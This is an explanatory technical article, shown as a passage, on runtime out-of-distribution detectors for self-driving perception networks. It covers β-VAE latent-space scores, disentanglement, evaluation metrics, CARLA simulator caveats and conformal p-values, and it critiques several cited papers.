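# Runtime detection of unfamiliar scenes for self-driving perception, tested in driving simulators

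## Unfamiliar scenes, perception networks and driving simulators

A self-driving car depends on a perception network, a neural network that turns camera images, or distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar), into distances, objects or steering commands. Engineers train the network on recorded examples, and its output can be wrong when the road ahead differs from them. A runtime out-of-distribution detector is a second program that runs alongside the network while the car drives. It compares each incoming image with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference is too large, so that the car can slow down or pass control to another system. Researchers often test these detectors in driving simulators such as CARLA, an open-source program that lets them adjust the weather, light, roads and traffic.

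### A steering network in heavy rain

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) give an example of the failure in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained DAVE-II, a steering network from NVIDIA, on camera images from two CARLA scenes, which are short runs of consecutive images that share conditions such as rain, light and road. On a straight road, with rain and brightness inside the range of the training images, the network steered accurately. When the team set precipitation to 60%, above anything in the training images, the network steered wrongly and the car hit a side wall. In another run, the network steered accurately for ten seconds, then wrongly after they raised brightness from 20% to 50%.

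The 60% is a position on a simulator scale from 0 (no rain) to 100 (heavy rain). According to CARLA's *Python API reference*, the weather settings change only the colour camera's picture, not the vehicle's physics or the other sensors. So the simulated road was no more slippery at 60% than at zero, and the altered picture is enough to explain the crash. The example is therefore a clean demonstration of a perception failure, though a narrower one than "a car crashed in heavy rain" suggests. It also involves one network with very little training data, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

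Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that a car with a rain alarm could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar. As documented, CARLA's simulated rain does not affect those sensors, so this remedy would probably work better in the simulator than on a wet road.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it is unlike the model's training data, and in-distribution otherwise. The label therefore depends on the model. The image at 60% rain was OOD for this steering network but would be in-distribution for a network trained on every rain level.

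*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. X stands for the inputs (here, images) and Y for the correct answers (here, steering angles or object names). New data are in-distribution when the joint probability P(X, Y) is the same as in training, and OOD when it differs. But a detector has to judge single images or short runs of them, and a single image has no distribution, so a working substitute for the definition is needed. In a simulator, the usual substitute is the range of the settings. Ramakrishna and colleagues give every image a value for each feature, meaning a nameable condition such as precipitation or brightness, and count the image as OOD if any value falls outside the training range. In their main experiments, the training range for precipitation was 0 to 50, so a frame at 60 was OOD and a frame at 50 was not. The rule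 gives every frame an exact label, but it imposes a sharp cutoff on a gradual change, so a frame at 51 would count as OOD even though it would look almost the same as a frame at 50.

In safety engineering, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the car to operate. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show how being outside this domain differs from being unfamiliar to the model. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, although the model may not have learned that sign from the few training images that include it. The makers have promised safe driving in the second case, so a detector must measure how familiar a scene is to the model and cannot just check a list of permitted conditions.

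Unfamiliar input comes in several kinds, and a detector built for one can be useless for another.

The steering example involves a change of appearance. Rain, fog, darkness or a blurred lens alters the picture, but the road and the correct steering angle stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the input distribution P(X) changes but the correct answer for a given input, P(Y | X), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

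A scene can also be unfamiliar because it contains a new kind of object. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo, which is absent from training sets full of cars and pedestrians. It lists separately familiar objects with an unfamiliar part, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar. Researchers class new object categories as "semantic shift", but surveys define the term slightly differently. Li and colleagues describe a change in P(Y), while Tamang and colleagues describe a change in P(Y | X). Li and colleagues also note that research on "OOD detection" mostly concerns new classes, so a detector that does well on rain and brightness has passed a different test from the one much of the field has in mind.

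A semantic anomaly is a combination of familiar things that misleads the system. A typical example is a stop sign printed on a billboard. The training data contain both stop signs and billboards, and each patch of the image is ordinary, but braking for the sign would be a mistake. A method that scores how unusual the pixels are is unlikely to detect this kind of anomaly.

Finally, some changes exist only across frames. Ramakrishna and colleagues treat as a separate problem whether the current image differs from the ones just before it. The result can differ from a comparison with the training set. A drive that begins and ends in extreme rain is OOD throughout but never changes, while a sudden switch between two familiar light levels is a change between two in-distribution images. Frames can also be ordinary individually but follow each other in an order that no training sequence contains,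 as when an object jumps across the road between two images. A detector that scores each frame alone cannot detect an unfamiliar order.

### Encoders and variational autoencoders

A small colour camera image of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers. Comparing a new image with the training images pixel by pixel works badly, because moving the car half a metre changes nearly every pixel while the scene stays the same. Many detectors therefore start with an encoder, a neural network that compresses the image into a short list of numbers called latent variables. The encoder that Ramakrishna and colleagues chose for their CARLA experiments produces 30 latent variables.

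The meanings of these entries come from training rather than being assigned in advance. During training, a second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild the original image from the short list. If the rebuilt image is close to the original, the list must have kept most of what was in the picture. An encoder and decoder trained together this way form an autoencoder.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds some deliberate blur. For each latent variable the encoder gives a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe a bell curve, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. Training then maximises

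E[log p(x | z)] − β · D(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, 1)),

where x is the image and z the list of latent variables. The first term rewards faithful rebuilding. The second is a penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and here it compares the encoder's bell curves q(z | x) with the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For one latent variable it works out as

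D = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

A variable with mean 0 and variance 1 pays nothing. Shift the mean to 2 and the penalty is 2.

The two terms conflict because faithful rebuilding needs the latent variables to differ from image to image, while the penalty pushes them all towards the same curve. β sets the balance between them. At β = 1 the model is the ordinary VAE, and above 1 it is usually called a β-VAE. A moderately higher β can lead individual latent variables to follow individual features, so that one changes mostly with brightness and another mostly with rain. If β is too high, the latent variables lose all information about the image, which Ramakrishna and colleagues saw with their CARLA images at β = 1.9. Choosing β and the number of latent variables is a large part of the design work.

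An autoencoder can be used to detect unfamiliar scenes in two common ways. One is to reconstruct the image and measure the error, on the assumption that a decoder trained on light rain will reconstruct heavy rain poorly. The other is to drop the decoder after training and check whether the latent variables have unusual values. Ramakrishna and colleagues use the second method, partly because reconstruction error is less reliable for images near the edge of the training data.

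In both designs the encoder is separate from the perception network, even when the same images trained both. An alarm therefore means that the image is unusual by the encoder's measure, not that the steering is wrong. A strange building beside the road may trigger an alarm without affecting the steering, and a small smudge that ruins the steering may barely change the latent variables.

### What CARLA provides

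*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source driving simulator built on Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine. A server simulates and renders the world. The researcher writes a client program that sends steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. The client can also change the weather, light and traffic density. The original version had two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of drivable road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. Later versions replaced the fixed combinations with continuous scales for cloud, rain, puddles, wind, fog and the sun's position, and added sensors such as lidar and radar.

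Simulators are attractive for work on OOD detection mainly because a researcher can change one condition and hold the rest fixed, which is impossible on a real road. But according to CARLA's documentation, more rain does not create puddles or wet the road unless the user sets those separately, so an experiment that only increases precipitation may show a combination that never occurs outdoors. Brightness is not among CARLA's documented weather settings. Ramakrishna and colleagues list it separately from weather in their own scene-description language, so their 60% brightness does not automatically transfer to other experiments.

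CARLA can also output exact labels, including the true distance and object class of every pixel, the position of every moving object, and a record of each collision. For real images, people have to produce much of this by hand. Because simulated crashes hurt nobody, researchers can also run tests that would be too dangerous to stage on a street. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a child running into the road ahead of the car.

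Their paper already contained the basic design of many later experiments. They trained driving systems in one town under four weather conditions and tested them in the other town under two new conditions. An OOD experiment adds a detector to this setup and tests whether it raises an alarm.

The realism of CARLA's images depends on the version. The project announced a move to Unreal Engine 5.5 for better camera images (CARLA, 2024), and later a tool that restyles the weather, lighting and architecture of rendered images from a text prompt (CARLA, 2025). That tool is part of version 0.9.16, which still runs on the older engine. Even recent experiments may not use the newer graphics. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, used version 0.9.15.

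Repeatability is the advantage that needs the most qualification. Runs in CARLA's default mode are hard to repeat because the length of each simulated time step depends on how fast the computer runs. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* lists the conditions for identical physics and collisions: the server must wait for the client at every step, the time step must be fixed, and the user must reload the world before each repetition and send commands in batches. Simulated traffic also needs a fixed random seed, an option added in the release described in CARLA's *What better way to round off the year* (2020).

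In measurements, simulators have been less repeatable than the manual suggests. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated scenarios with cars and pedestrians and found positions up to 59 cm from the average path. They reduced the deviation to 1 cm, their limit for verification work, only by keeping the computer's load at 75% or less and stopping each run at the first collision. In *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), five runs of one scenario with the same seed matched exactly until a collision, then produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports that sensor data can also differ for the same state of the system, and for that reason it uses five runs of every test.

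How much variation between simulator runs matters depends on the experiment. Saving the images first and feeding the same files to several detectors makes the comparison fair, whatever the physics engine did. But if an alarm changes who is steering, small differences can grow until one run ends in a crash and the next doesn't, so a single run is only one sample of the possible outcomes.

### Measuring a detector

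The counts below are invented. Suppose a test has 1,000 frames, of which 200 are OOD.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD frames | 180 (true positives) | 20 (misses, or false negatives) | 200 |
| In-distribution frames | 40 (false alarms, or false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of OOD frames that set off the alarm (180 of 200, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution frames that set it off (40 of 800, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms raised on OOD frames (180 of 220, or about 82%). The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 86%.

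Precision and F1 depend heavily on how many OOD frames the test contains. On a road where one frame in a thousand is OOD, the same detector would catch 90 of the 100 OOD frames in a sample of 100,000 and raise 4,995 false alarms. Recall would still be 90% and the false positive rate 5%, but precision would drop from 82% to under 2%. A simulator test in which a large part of each scene is OOD therefore can't measure the precision a driver would experience.

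Ramakrishna and colleagues swap the formulas for precision and recall, although they describe both measures correctly in words. The swap doesn't affect F1, but it makes their separate precision and recall figures harder to interpret, along with their "minimum sensitivity", which they define using recall.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD frames but also raises more false alarms. In the invented test, a lower threshold might increase the true positive rate from 90% to 97% and the false positive rate from 5% to 15%. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD frame scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.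 AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't determine which threshold a car should use.

Detection delay is the time, or number of frames, between the change in the scene and the alarm. At 13 frames per second, a false positive rate of 5% per frame would mean about 39 false alarms a minute, so designers often have the detector accumulate evidence over several frames before it raises an alarm. A 13-frame delay at that rate lasts one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. Delay can also affect other metrics. If the frames before the alarm count as misses, the same detector with a 13-frame delay can reach at most 93.5% recall in a test with 200 consecutive OOD frames, and at most 50% in a test with 26.

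### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem can bound a detector's false alarms on any road and in any weather, provided the theorem's assumptions hold. The usual assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. Consecutive video frames fit this assumption poorly, and the theorem does not show whether a given drive meets it.

Simulator experiments are best at showing cause. If only the rain setting changed and the alarm came on, the change in rain triggered it, unless normal variation between runs did. They can also show that a failure is possible, as the steering example does. They are poor at showing how often failures happen, because the experimenter decides how often it rains, and their realism is limited. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, the agreement between repeated runs, from accuracy, the agreement with the real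 world, and a perfectly repeatable simulator can still be inaccurate.

Timing measurements show whether a detector can keep up with the camera when it runs on the researchers' computer. They apply to a car only to the extent that the car's computer, and the other programs running on it, are similar to those in the test.

Recorded road images contain real rain, glare and clutter, but the researcher has less control because several conditions change together and the labels are often coarse. The recording also can't respond to the alarm, so even if the alarm should have made the car brake, the next frame shows what happened without braking.

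Reports from deployed vehicles are the only evidence here that involves real traffic and real consequences. They can establish that an event took place, and sometimes what the software did. They usually cannot show what would have happened with a different detector. Nor can they usually provide a false alarm rate, unless the operator also publishes data on the uneventful miles. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, a document meant to bring such material together. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended conditions. They want it to cover the years of operation as well as development, because the environment keeps changing after testing ends.

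## Building a detector from a latent space

An encoder turns a camera image into a list of means and variances, which the detector must reduce to one number that it can compare with a threshold. This number, called a nonconformity score, should be high when an image looks unlike the training data. Designers hold back some in-distribution images, called the calibration set, to find out which scores are normal. The choice of score matters more than the threshold, because adjusting the threshold can't help if the score doesn't respond to the change the detector is meant to catch.

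### Three scores

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built detectors around two common scores and tried both on a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. One is the reconstruction error of a VAE,

α(x) = ‖x − x′‖²,

where x is the image and x′ is the decoder's copy of it. The computer subtracts the two pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. Each random draw from the latent variables gives a slightly different copy, so Cai and Koutsoukos make 5, 10 or 20 copies of every image and score each one.

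This score assumes that the VAE reproduces familiar scenes better than unfamiliar ones, which isn't always true. On one drive within the training conditions, the score rose briefly because the VAE had reproduced a speed limit sign badly. Small objects can also have little effect on the score. In a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, a child who appears 10 pixels wide and 10 high accounts for only 300 of the 120,000 colour values.

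The other score comes from deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD), a network without a decoder, trained only to detect anomalies. It maps each image to a point φ(x; W), where W stands for the network's weights. Training pulls the points for all n training images towards a centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖².

The second sum runs over the network's layers and discourages large weights, with λ setting how strongly. After training, the score is the distance from the centre:

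α(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖².

A network that mapped every image to c would reduce the distance term to zero but detect nothing. To prevent this, Cai and Koutsoukos set c to the average output for the training images and fix it before the main training. They also leave out bias terms, the constants that would let the network output c for any image. Their network represents each image with 1,568 numbers, none of which has to correspond to rain or light, so the distance can show that an image is unusual but not why.

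Ramakrishna and colleagues wanted an alarm that also names its cause, so they score the latent variables themselves. Their score is the average divergence from the standard normal distribution over L selected latent variables:

α(x) = (1/L) Σ D(q(zᵢ | x) ‖ N(0, 1)).

By the formula for D in the previous section, a latent variable with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25 has a divergence of ½ (2.25 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1), or 1.44. Suppose this variable reacts to heavy rain while all the others stay at a divergence of 0.1. If the score is an average over five latent variables, it rises from 0.1 to 0.37. If it is an average over thirty, it rises only to 0.14, which is much easier to confuse with normal variation. This is the reason to select a few latent variables instead of using them all.

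Unlike the other two scores, the divergence score measures distance from the standard normal distribution rather than from the training images. It squares the mean, so means of −1.5 and 1.5 give the same score. It can also score an unfamiliar image lower than the familiar ones. Suppose the training images all have a mean near 1.5, an unfamiliar image has a mean of 0, and the variance is 0.25 for all of them. The training images then score about 1.44 and the unfamiliar image scores 0.32. Comparison with the calibration set doesn't help, because only unusually high scores trigger the alarm.

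### What β changes

The β-VAE objective multiplies the combined divergence of all n latent variables by β. At β = 1.4, the latent variable with a divergence of 1.44 therefore adds 2.02 to the penalty. Its departure from the standard normal improves the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 2.02.

It isn't obvious why a larger penalty should make separate latent variables follow separate features, a property known as disentanglement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, offer an explanation. They split the average divergence over the training images into three parts:

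average D = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ D(q(zᵢ) ‖ N(0, 1)).

I(x; z) is the information that the latent variables carry about the image. TC, the total correlation, is zero when the latent variables are independent of each other. The last part compares each latent variable's overall distribution, across all images, with the standard normal. Chen and colleagues attribute the disentanglement to the penalty on TC. But β multiplies all three parts, so a high β also reduces the information about the image and can leave a β-VAE with useless latent variables. Their variant, β-TCVAE, raises the penalty on TC alone, and it separated the features better than a β-VAE on images of simple shapes and artificial faces. Ramakrishna and colleagues cite β-TCVAE but keep the β-VAE because it has a single setting to tune, although β-TCVAE also has only one.

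Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, show the effect on simple pictures of a blob that differ only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the position over four latent variables, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. In another experiment, on simple shapes, they gradually raised the amount of information the model could keep. The model encoded position first, then size, then shape and finally rotation. They argue that drawing a shape in the wrong place gets the most pixels wrong, so encoding position reduces the error most when the model can keep only a little information.

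On a road, the same logic favours brightness over a pedestrian, because brightness changes every pixel and a pedestrian changes few. This fits the results in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2020), where none of the β-VAEs could reconstruct the pedestrians in real driving images. When backgrounds varied a lot, all the latent variables encoded the background, and raising their number to 100 didn't help.

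### Sorting the training scenes

Ramakrishna and colleagues start with labelled scenes and sort them into partitions, sets in which mainly one feature varies. A clustering program first collects small groups of images that differ in one feature and match in the rest. The partition for that feature combines all of these groups.

The team used eight training scenes from CARLA, each with 750 images. Three scenes, with rain at 5%, 40% and 50%, form the rain partition. Another three, with brightness at 9%, 25% and 40%, form the brightness partition. The remaining two have neither rain nor added brightness and belong to no partition. The team trained the β-VAE on 4,000 of the 6,000 images and used the other 2,000 as the calibration set.

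Other factors vary within the partitions more than the definition suggests. In the rain partition, brightness is either 0% or 10%, and the scenes come from two different road segments. With only three scenes per partition, a difference between scenes could come from the road as easily as from the rain. One illustration in the paper groups images at 22% rain and 9% brightness with images at 50% for both, so brightness changes more than rain in a "precipitation" partition. A simulator could have avoided these problems, since the same road can be driven again at every rain level.

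### Searching for β and the number of latent variables

To choose β and n, the team needed a measure of how well a trained β-VAE separates the features. They took the mutual information gap (MIG) from Chen and colleagues. Mutual information, I(L; f), is the amount by which knowing latent variable L reduces the uncertainty about feature f. The entropy H(f) is the uncertainty beforehand. For three equally common rain levels, it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For each of the K features, let L₁ be the latent variable with the most information about it and L₂ the runner-up. Then

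MIG = (1/K) Σ [I(L₁; f) − I(L₂; f)] / H(f).

If the best latent variable held 0.95 bits of information about rain and the second-best held 0.16, rain would contribute a normalized gap of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best value because a high value for L₁ alone can mislead. Several latent variables might each hold a mixture of rain and brightness, or duplicate each other.

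The formula doesn't require the latent variable most informative about rain to differ from the one most informative about brightness. As *FAVAE* (2019) points out, the gap can be large even when a single latent variable collects all the features, because the second most informative variable then has little information about any of them.

Testing one pair of β and n requires training a new β-VAE for up to 100 passes through the images. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests. After a few random trials, it fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the results so far. The model predicts the MIG of every untried pair, with an uncertainty, and the search next tests the pair with the largest expected improvement on the best result yet. The team compared this with trying a grid of pairs and with picking pairs at random, for n from 30 to 200 and β from 1 to 5.

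| Search method | Planned trials | Time | Best MIG | Chosen n and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 360 | 182 hours | 0.0017 | 30 and 1.4 |
| Random | 50 | 20 hours | 0.00032 | 40 and 1.5 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50 | 14 hours | 0.0018 | 30 and 1.4 |

Bayesian optimisation found the same setting as the full grid search in less than a tenth of the time, partly because it was allowed to stop early. That setting has 30 latent variables, the smallest number in the search, so the true optimum may be lower.

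The larger problem is that the winning score is only 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three scenes in each partition are equally long, so H(f) is 1.58 bits, and the best latent variable holds on average about 0.003 bits more information about the features than the second best. A score this low can mean that no latent variable holds much information about the features or that two of them hold nearly the same amount, and MIG can't distinguish these cases. MIG may still be useful for ranking candidates, and the team's CARLA detectors performed best when MIG was used to choose the settings. But the score doesn't support the idea that the chosen β-VAE has one latent variable for rain and another for brightness.

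### Choosing the detector and the reasoners

The next step is to pick the latent variables to watch. For each scene in a partition, the program takes every pair of consecutive images, computes the divergence of each latent variable in both, and records the absolute difference. It averages these differences over the scene, then ranks the latent variables by the variance of their averages across the scenes in the partition.

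The ranking favors latent variables whose average frame-to-frame change differs between scenes. Suppose a variable's average change is 0.1 in light rain, 0.4 in moderate rain and 0.7 in heavier rain. The variance of these averages is 0.06. If the average change were 0.5 in all three scenes, the variance would be zero and the variable would drop to the bottom of the list, even though its value changes a lot from frame to frame.

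The top latent variables from all partitions form the detector, which determines whether an image is unfamiliar. The highest-ranked variable in each partition becomes the reasoner for that partition's feature. If the detector and the rain reasoner both raise an alarm, the system attributes the problem to rain. If only the detector raises one, something other than the known features has probably changed. The alarms depend on a statistical test, described in the next section, that accumulates the scores over several frames.

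In CARLA the procedure gave these variances for the top four latent variables in each partition:

| Latent variable | Rain partition | Brightness partition |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| L25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| L0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| L29 | 0.02 | outside the top four |
| L20 | outside the top four | 0.07 |

The detector therefore uses five latent variables of the thirty, with L2 as the rain reasoner and L25 as the brightness reasoner. (The paper gives the number per partition as four but elsewhere lists five. The union is the same either way.)

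L25 is a plausible choice for brightness, where its variance is nearly twice that of the next candidate. L2 is a weaker choice for rain because its variance is almost as high in the brightness partition, and L25 comes second for rain. Three latent variables appear in both columns of the table. Each variance rests on only three scenes, so one unusual scene could change the ranking. Ramakrishna and colleagues accept that correlated features may share a latent variable, in which case they would identify both features as the cause. They justify using a single reasoner per feature by noting that the features in their simulated scenes were not highly correlated, but the table suggests that the β-VAE still mixed them in the latent space. The reasoners identified the right feature in the test scenes, so the slight separation was enough for those runs.

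The ranking rule also has a flaw. Rain stays at one level throughout each training scene, so an ideal rain variable would have one steady value at 5% rain, another at 40% and a third at 50%. Its frame-to-frame change would be zero in every scene, and the variance of that change would also be zero, so the rule would rank it last. The rule instead favors latent variables whose frame-to-frame change depends on the scene. This may happen to work for rain, because the streaks move between frames and heavier rain probably causes more change. There is less reason to expect it to work for brightness.

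The version by Sundar and colleagues avoids this flaw because it can select a steady latent variable. They trained a separate β-VAE for each feature on images that shared one value of that feature, such as daytime. For each latent variable, they then compared the average divergence on those images with the average on a mixed set that included night, and kept the variable with the largest difference. This requires one network per feature, and the designers must already have images of the condition they want to detect. Identifying the cause was also still difficult, because the traffic and pedestrian detectors used the same images, in which traffic and pedestrians increased together. The test therefore couldn't show which of the two either detector was responding to.

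Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues moved to a single β-VAE for all features in *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*, a short work-in-progress paper. They used 4,780 CARLA images with three levels of rain, three levels of light and two times of day. Their search also ended at β = 1.4 and n = 30, but with a MIG of 0.000072, a twenty-fifth of the later paper's value. They kept nine latent variables, with L30 for rain and L3 for light. The two papers show that the settings don't determine which latent variable follows rain, so designers have to redo the mapping whenever they retrain. They are not a clean test of repeatability, however, because their training images differed.

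### Which latent variables carry information

This team's two papers also contradict each other on which latent variables are informative. In the later paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues plot the latent variables and describe the cluster near mean 0 and variance 1 as informative and those farther out as uninformative. In the multi-class paper, they describe latent variables that diverge more from the standard normal as informative and those with a divergence close to zero as uninformative.

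The multi-class rule is the usual one. Burgess and colleagues treat each latent variable as a noisy channel. If its mean is 0 and its variance 1 for every image, the decoder receives only noise unrelated to what the camera recorded, and the channel has no capacity. The channel can carry information only if its mean differs between images or its variance shrinks, and either change raises the divergence. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) turns this into a definition, calling a latent variable informative if its expected divergence exceeds a threshold.

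For a single latent variable, the average divergence equals the information it carries plus the mismatch between its overall distribution and the standard normal. If the mean is 3 and the variance 1 for every image, the divergence is 4.5 and the information is zero. So a latent variable can have a high divergence and still be useless, as the later paper proposes. But a variable with a divergence near zero for every image can't carry much information, because the information is never larger than the average divergence.

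It is odd for a useless latent variable to lie far from the standard normal. The distance increases the penalty without any benefit, so training should have pushed the variable back. The team used a very low learning rate and 100 passes through the data, so training may have ended before the penalty had taken full effect.

The detector can work even if the later description is wrong, since the ranking rule doesn't use closeness to the standard normal. A latent variable that stays near mean 0 and variance 1 on all training images might make a good alarm, because its score is usually low and steady, so any jump stands out. In the team's plots, the five selected latent variables do separate the training images from overly bright ones. However, a variable that stays near the standard normal on all training images wouldn't be informative about rain or brightness, so it would be a poor basis for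 naming the cause.

### Why images alone do not settle the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning disentangled latent variables from unlabelled data is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Even a perfect search over β and n would not remove this limit.

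A rotation gives the intuition. Suppose one latent variable, a, follows rain, another, b, follows brightness, and the two are independent and standard normal. Now replace them with

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation will produce exactly the same images from them. But u and v each mix rain with brightness. Any reason to prefer one pair over the other has to come from something besides the images.

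Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that a β-VAE has a built-in tendency to line up its latent variables with features of the data. They argue that features which matter to different degrees for reconstruction need different amounts of precision, and the encoder can only set precision separately for each latent variable. This tendency offers little help when two features matter about equally. Locatello and colleagues also found in experiments that well-disentangled models seemingly can't be identified without labels, and they discussed the consequences for practitioners in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

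Ramakrishna and colleagues use labels to form the partitions, calculate MIG and choose the reasoners, so the theorem doesn't refute their design. But they don't use labels to train the individual β-VAEs. The labels only help to pick the best of the trained models, and if none of them separates rain from brightness, the search returns the least bad one. The top score was 0.0018, which looks very much like that outcome.

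### Putting the separation into the training

In *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) use the labels during training. Before training, they assign latent variable 3 to rain and latent variable 6 to the town. Their training images come from two CARLA towns, each in low and in moderate rain. The supervision is weak because the images are labelled only by these four groups, without exact values for each image.

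For two features, the loss is

loss = (1/6) [reconstruction + divergence + adaptation(rain) + isolation(rain) + adaptation(town) + isolation(town)].

The adaptation terms compare images from groups that differ in one feature, such as low and moderate rain in the same town. For rain, the adaptation terms penalise the network if latent variable 3 has the same distribution in both groups. The isolation terms penalise it if any other latent variable changes. The team doesn't expect complete separation in images as complex as CARLA's, so it writes these terms as rules in a fuzzy logic, which allows partial success.

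They also replace the score. On the calibration images, each assigned latent variable forms two clusters, one for each familiar value. The program fits a bell curve to each cluster and counts a new image as OOD if it is unlikely to belong to either. With only low and moderate rain in the training data, both dry weather and heavy rain are unfamiliar. This score can react to a departure in either direction, which the divergence from a standard normal can't be relied on to do.

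The resulting separation was much greater. Latent variable 3 had 0.36 units of mutual information with rain, compared with 0.01 for the next-highest variable, and latent variable 6 had 0.69 with the town, compared with 0.02. If the units are nats, as seems likely, 0.69 is the maximum possible for two equally common towns.

Rahiminasab and colleagues ran the earlier method on the same images. Its two best latent variables for rain both scored 0.28, and the same two were best for the town, at 0.16 and 0.15, so the same variables carried information about both features. The selection procedure then chose one latent variable, number 125, as the reasoner for both. As a detector of unfamiliar rain, it reached an AUROC of 0.7, against 0.98 for the new method. For an unfamiliar town, it reached 0.25, against 0.89. An AUROC of 0.25 is worse than guessing, and means that the detector usually rated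 the new town as more normal than the familiar ones.

This is the most direct evidence that the original way of choosing reasoners can fail, although the comparison was somewhat unfair to the original method. Rahiminasab and colleagues searched β from 2 to 10, which excluded the original value of 1.4. They also tested the method on the town, a feature for which its designers had not built a reasoner.

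Another result from the same experiment suggests that disentanglement is not enough. A competing method, trained on the similarity of image pairs, also had a latent variable with 0.69 units of information about the town, yet its AUROC for detecting a new town was about 0.5, no better than guessing. A latent variable can separate two known towns perfectly and still give a third town values in the same range as theirs. Mutual information and MIG describe only the familiar towns, so neither measures how the variable responds to an unfamiliar one.

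In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) shrink the encoder to fit a modest on-board computer. They train a smaller "student" network to reproduce the latent variables of the 2022 encoder, with versions of the adaptation and isolation terms as constraints. Removing half the neurons from each layer lowered the AUROC from 97% to about 86% for rain and from 88% to about 80% for the background. The loss for rain is considerable, although they describe performance as preserved.

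They also derive upper bounds on how far the student can violate its constraints on new images, assuming that the larger network is already disentangled and that the new images come from the same distribution as the training data. The bounds therefore do not cover how the latent variables behave in unfamiliar scenes.

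## What the statistical theory guarantees about false alarms

A score of 1.44 can be judged high or low only by comparing it with the scores of familiar images, which the calibration set provides. Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, turns the comparison into a p-value. Under one assumption, exchangeability, it also caps the rate at which familiar images cause alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos start from this theory, as do Ramakrishna and colleagues, but both groups depart from it to handle video, and the cap then no longer applies.

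### From a score to a p-value

Suppose the calibration set has n images and the new image has the score α. Its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ α) / (n + 1).

The formula adds 1 to the numerator and the denominator because both counts include the new image. If 4 of 99 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. The detector raises an alarm when p is at most ε, a threshold the designer picks.

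The new image and the calibration images are exchangeable if every ordering of the n + 1 images is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. In that case the chance of an alarm is at most ε, and the proof is short:

1. Rank all n + 1 scores from highest to lowest. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places.
2. If it lands in place k, then k − 1 calibration scores lie above it and p = k/(n + 1). Ties can only make p larger.
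3. An alarm requires k ≤ ε(n + 1), and at most ε(n + 1) places meet this condition.
4. Each place has probability 1/(n + 1), so the chance of an alarm is at most ε.

The proof does not depend on what the score measures, so it holds for a reconstruction error, a Deep SVDD distance or a divergence. It requires only that the designers fixed the score before looking at the calibration images.

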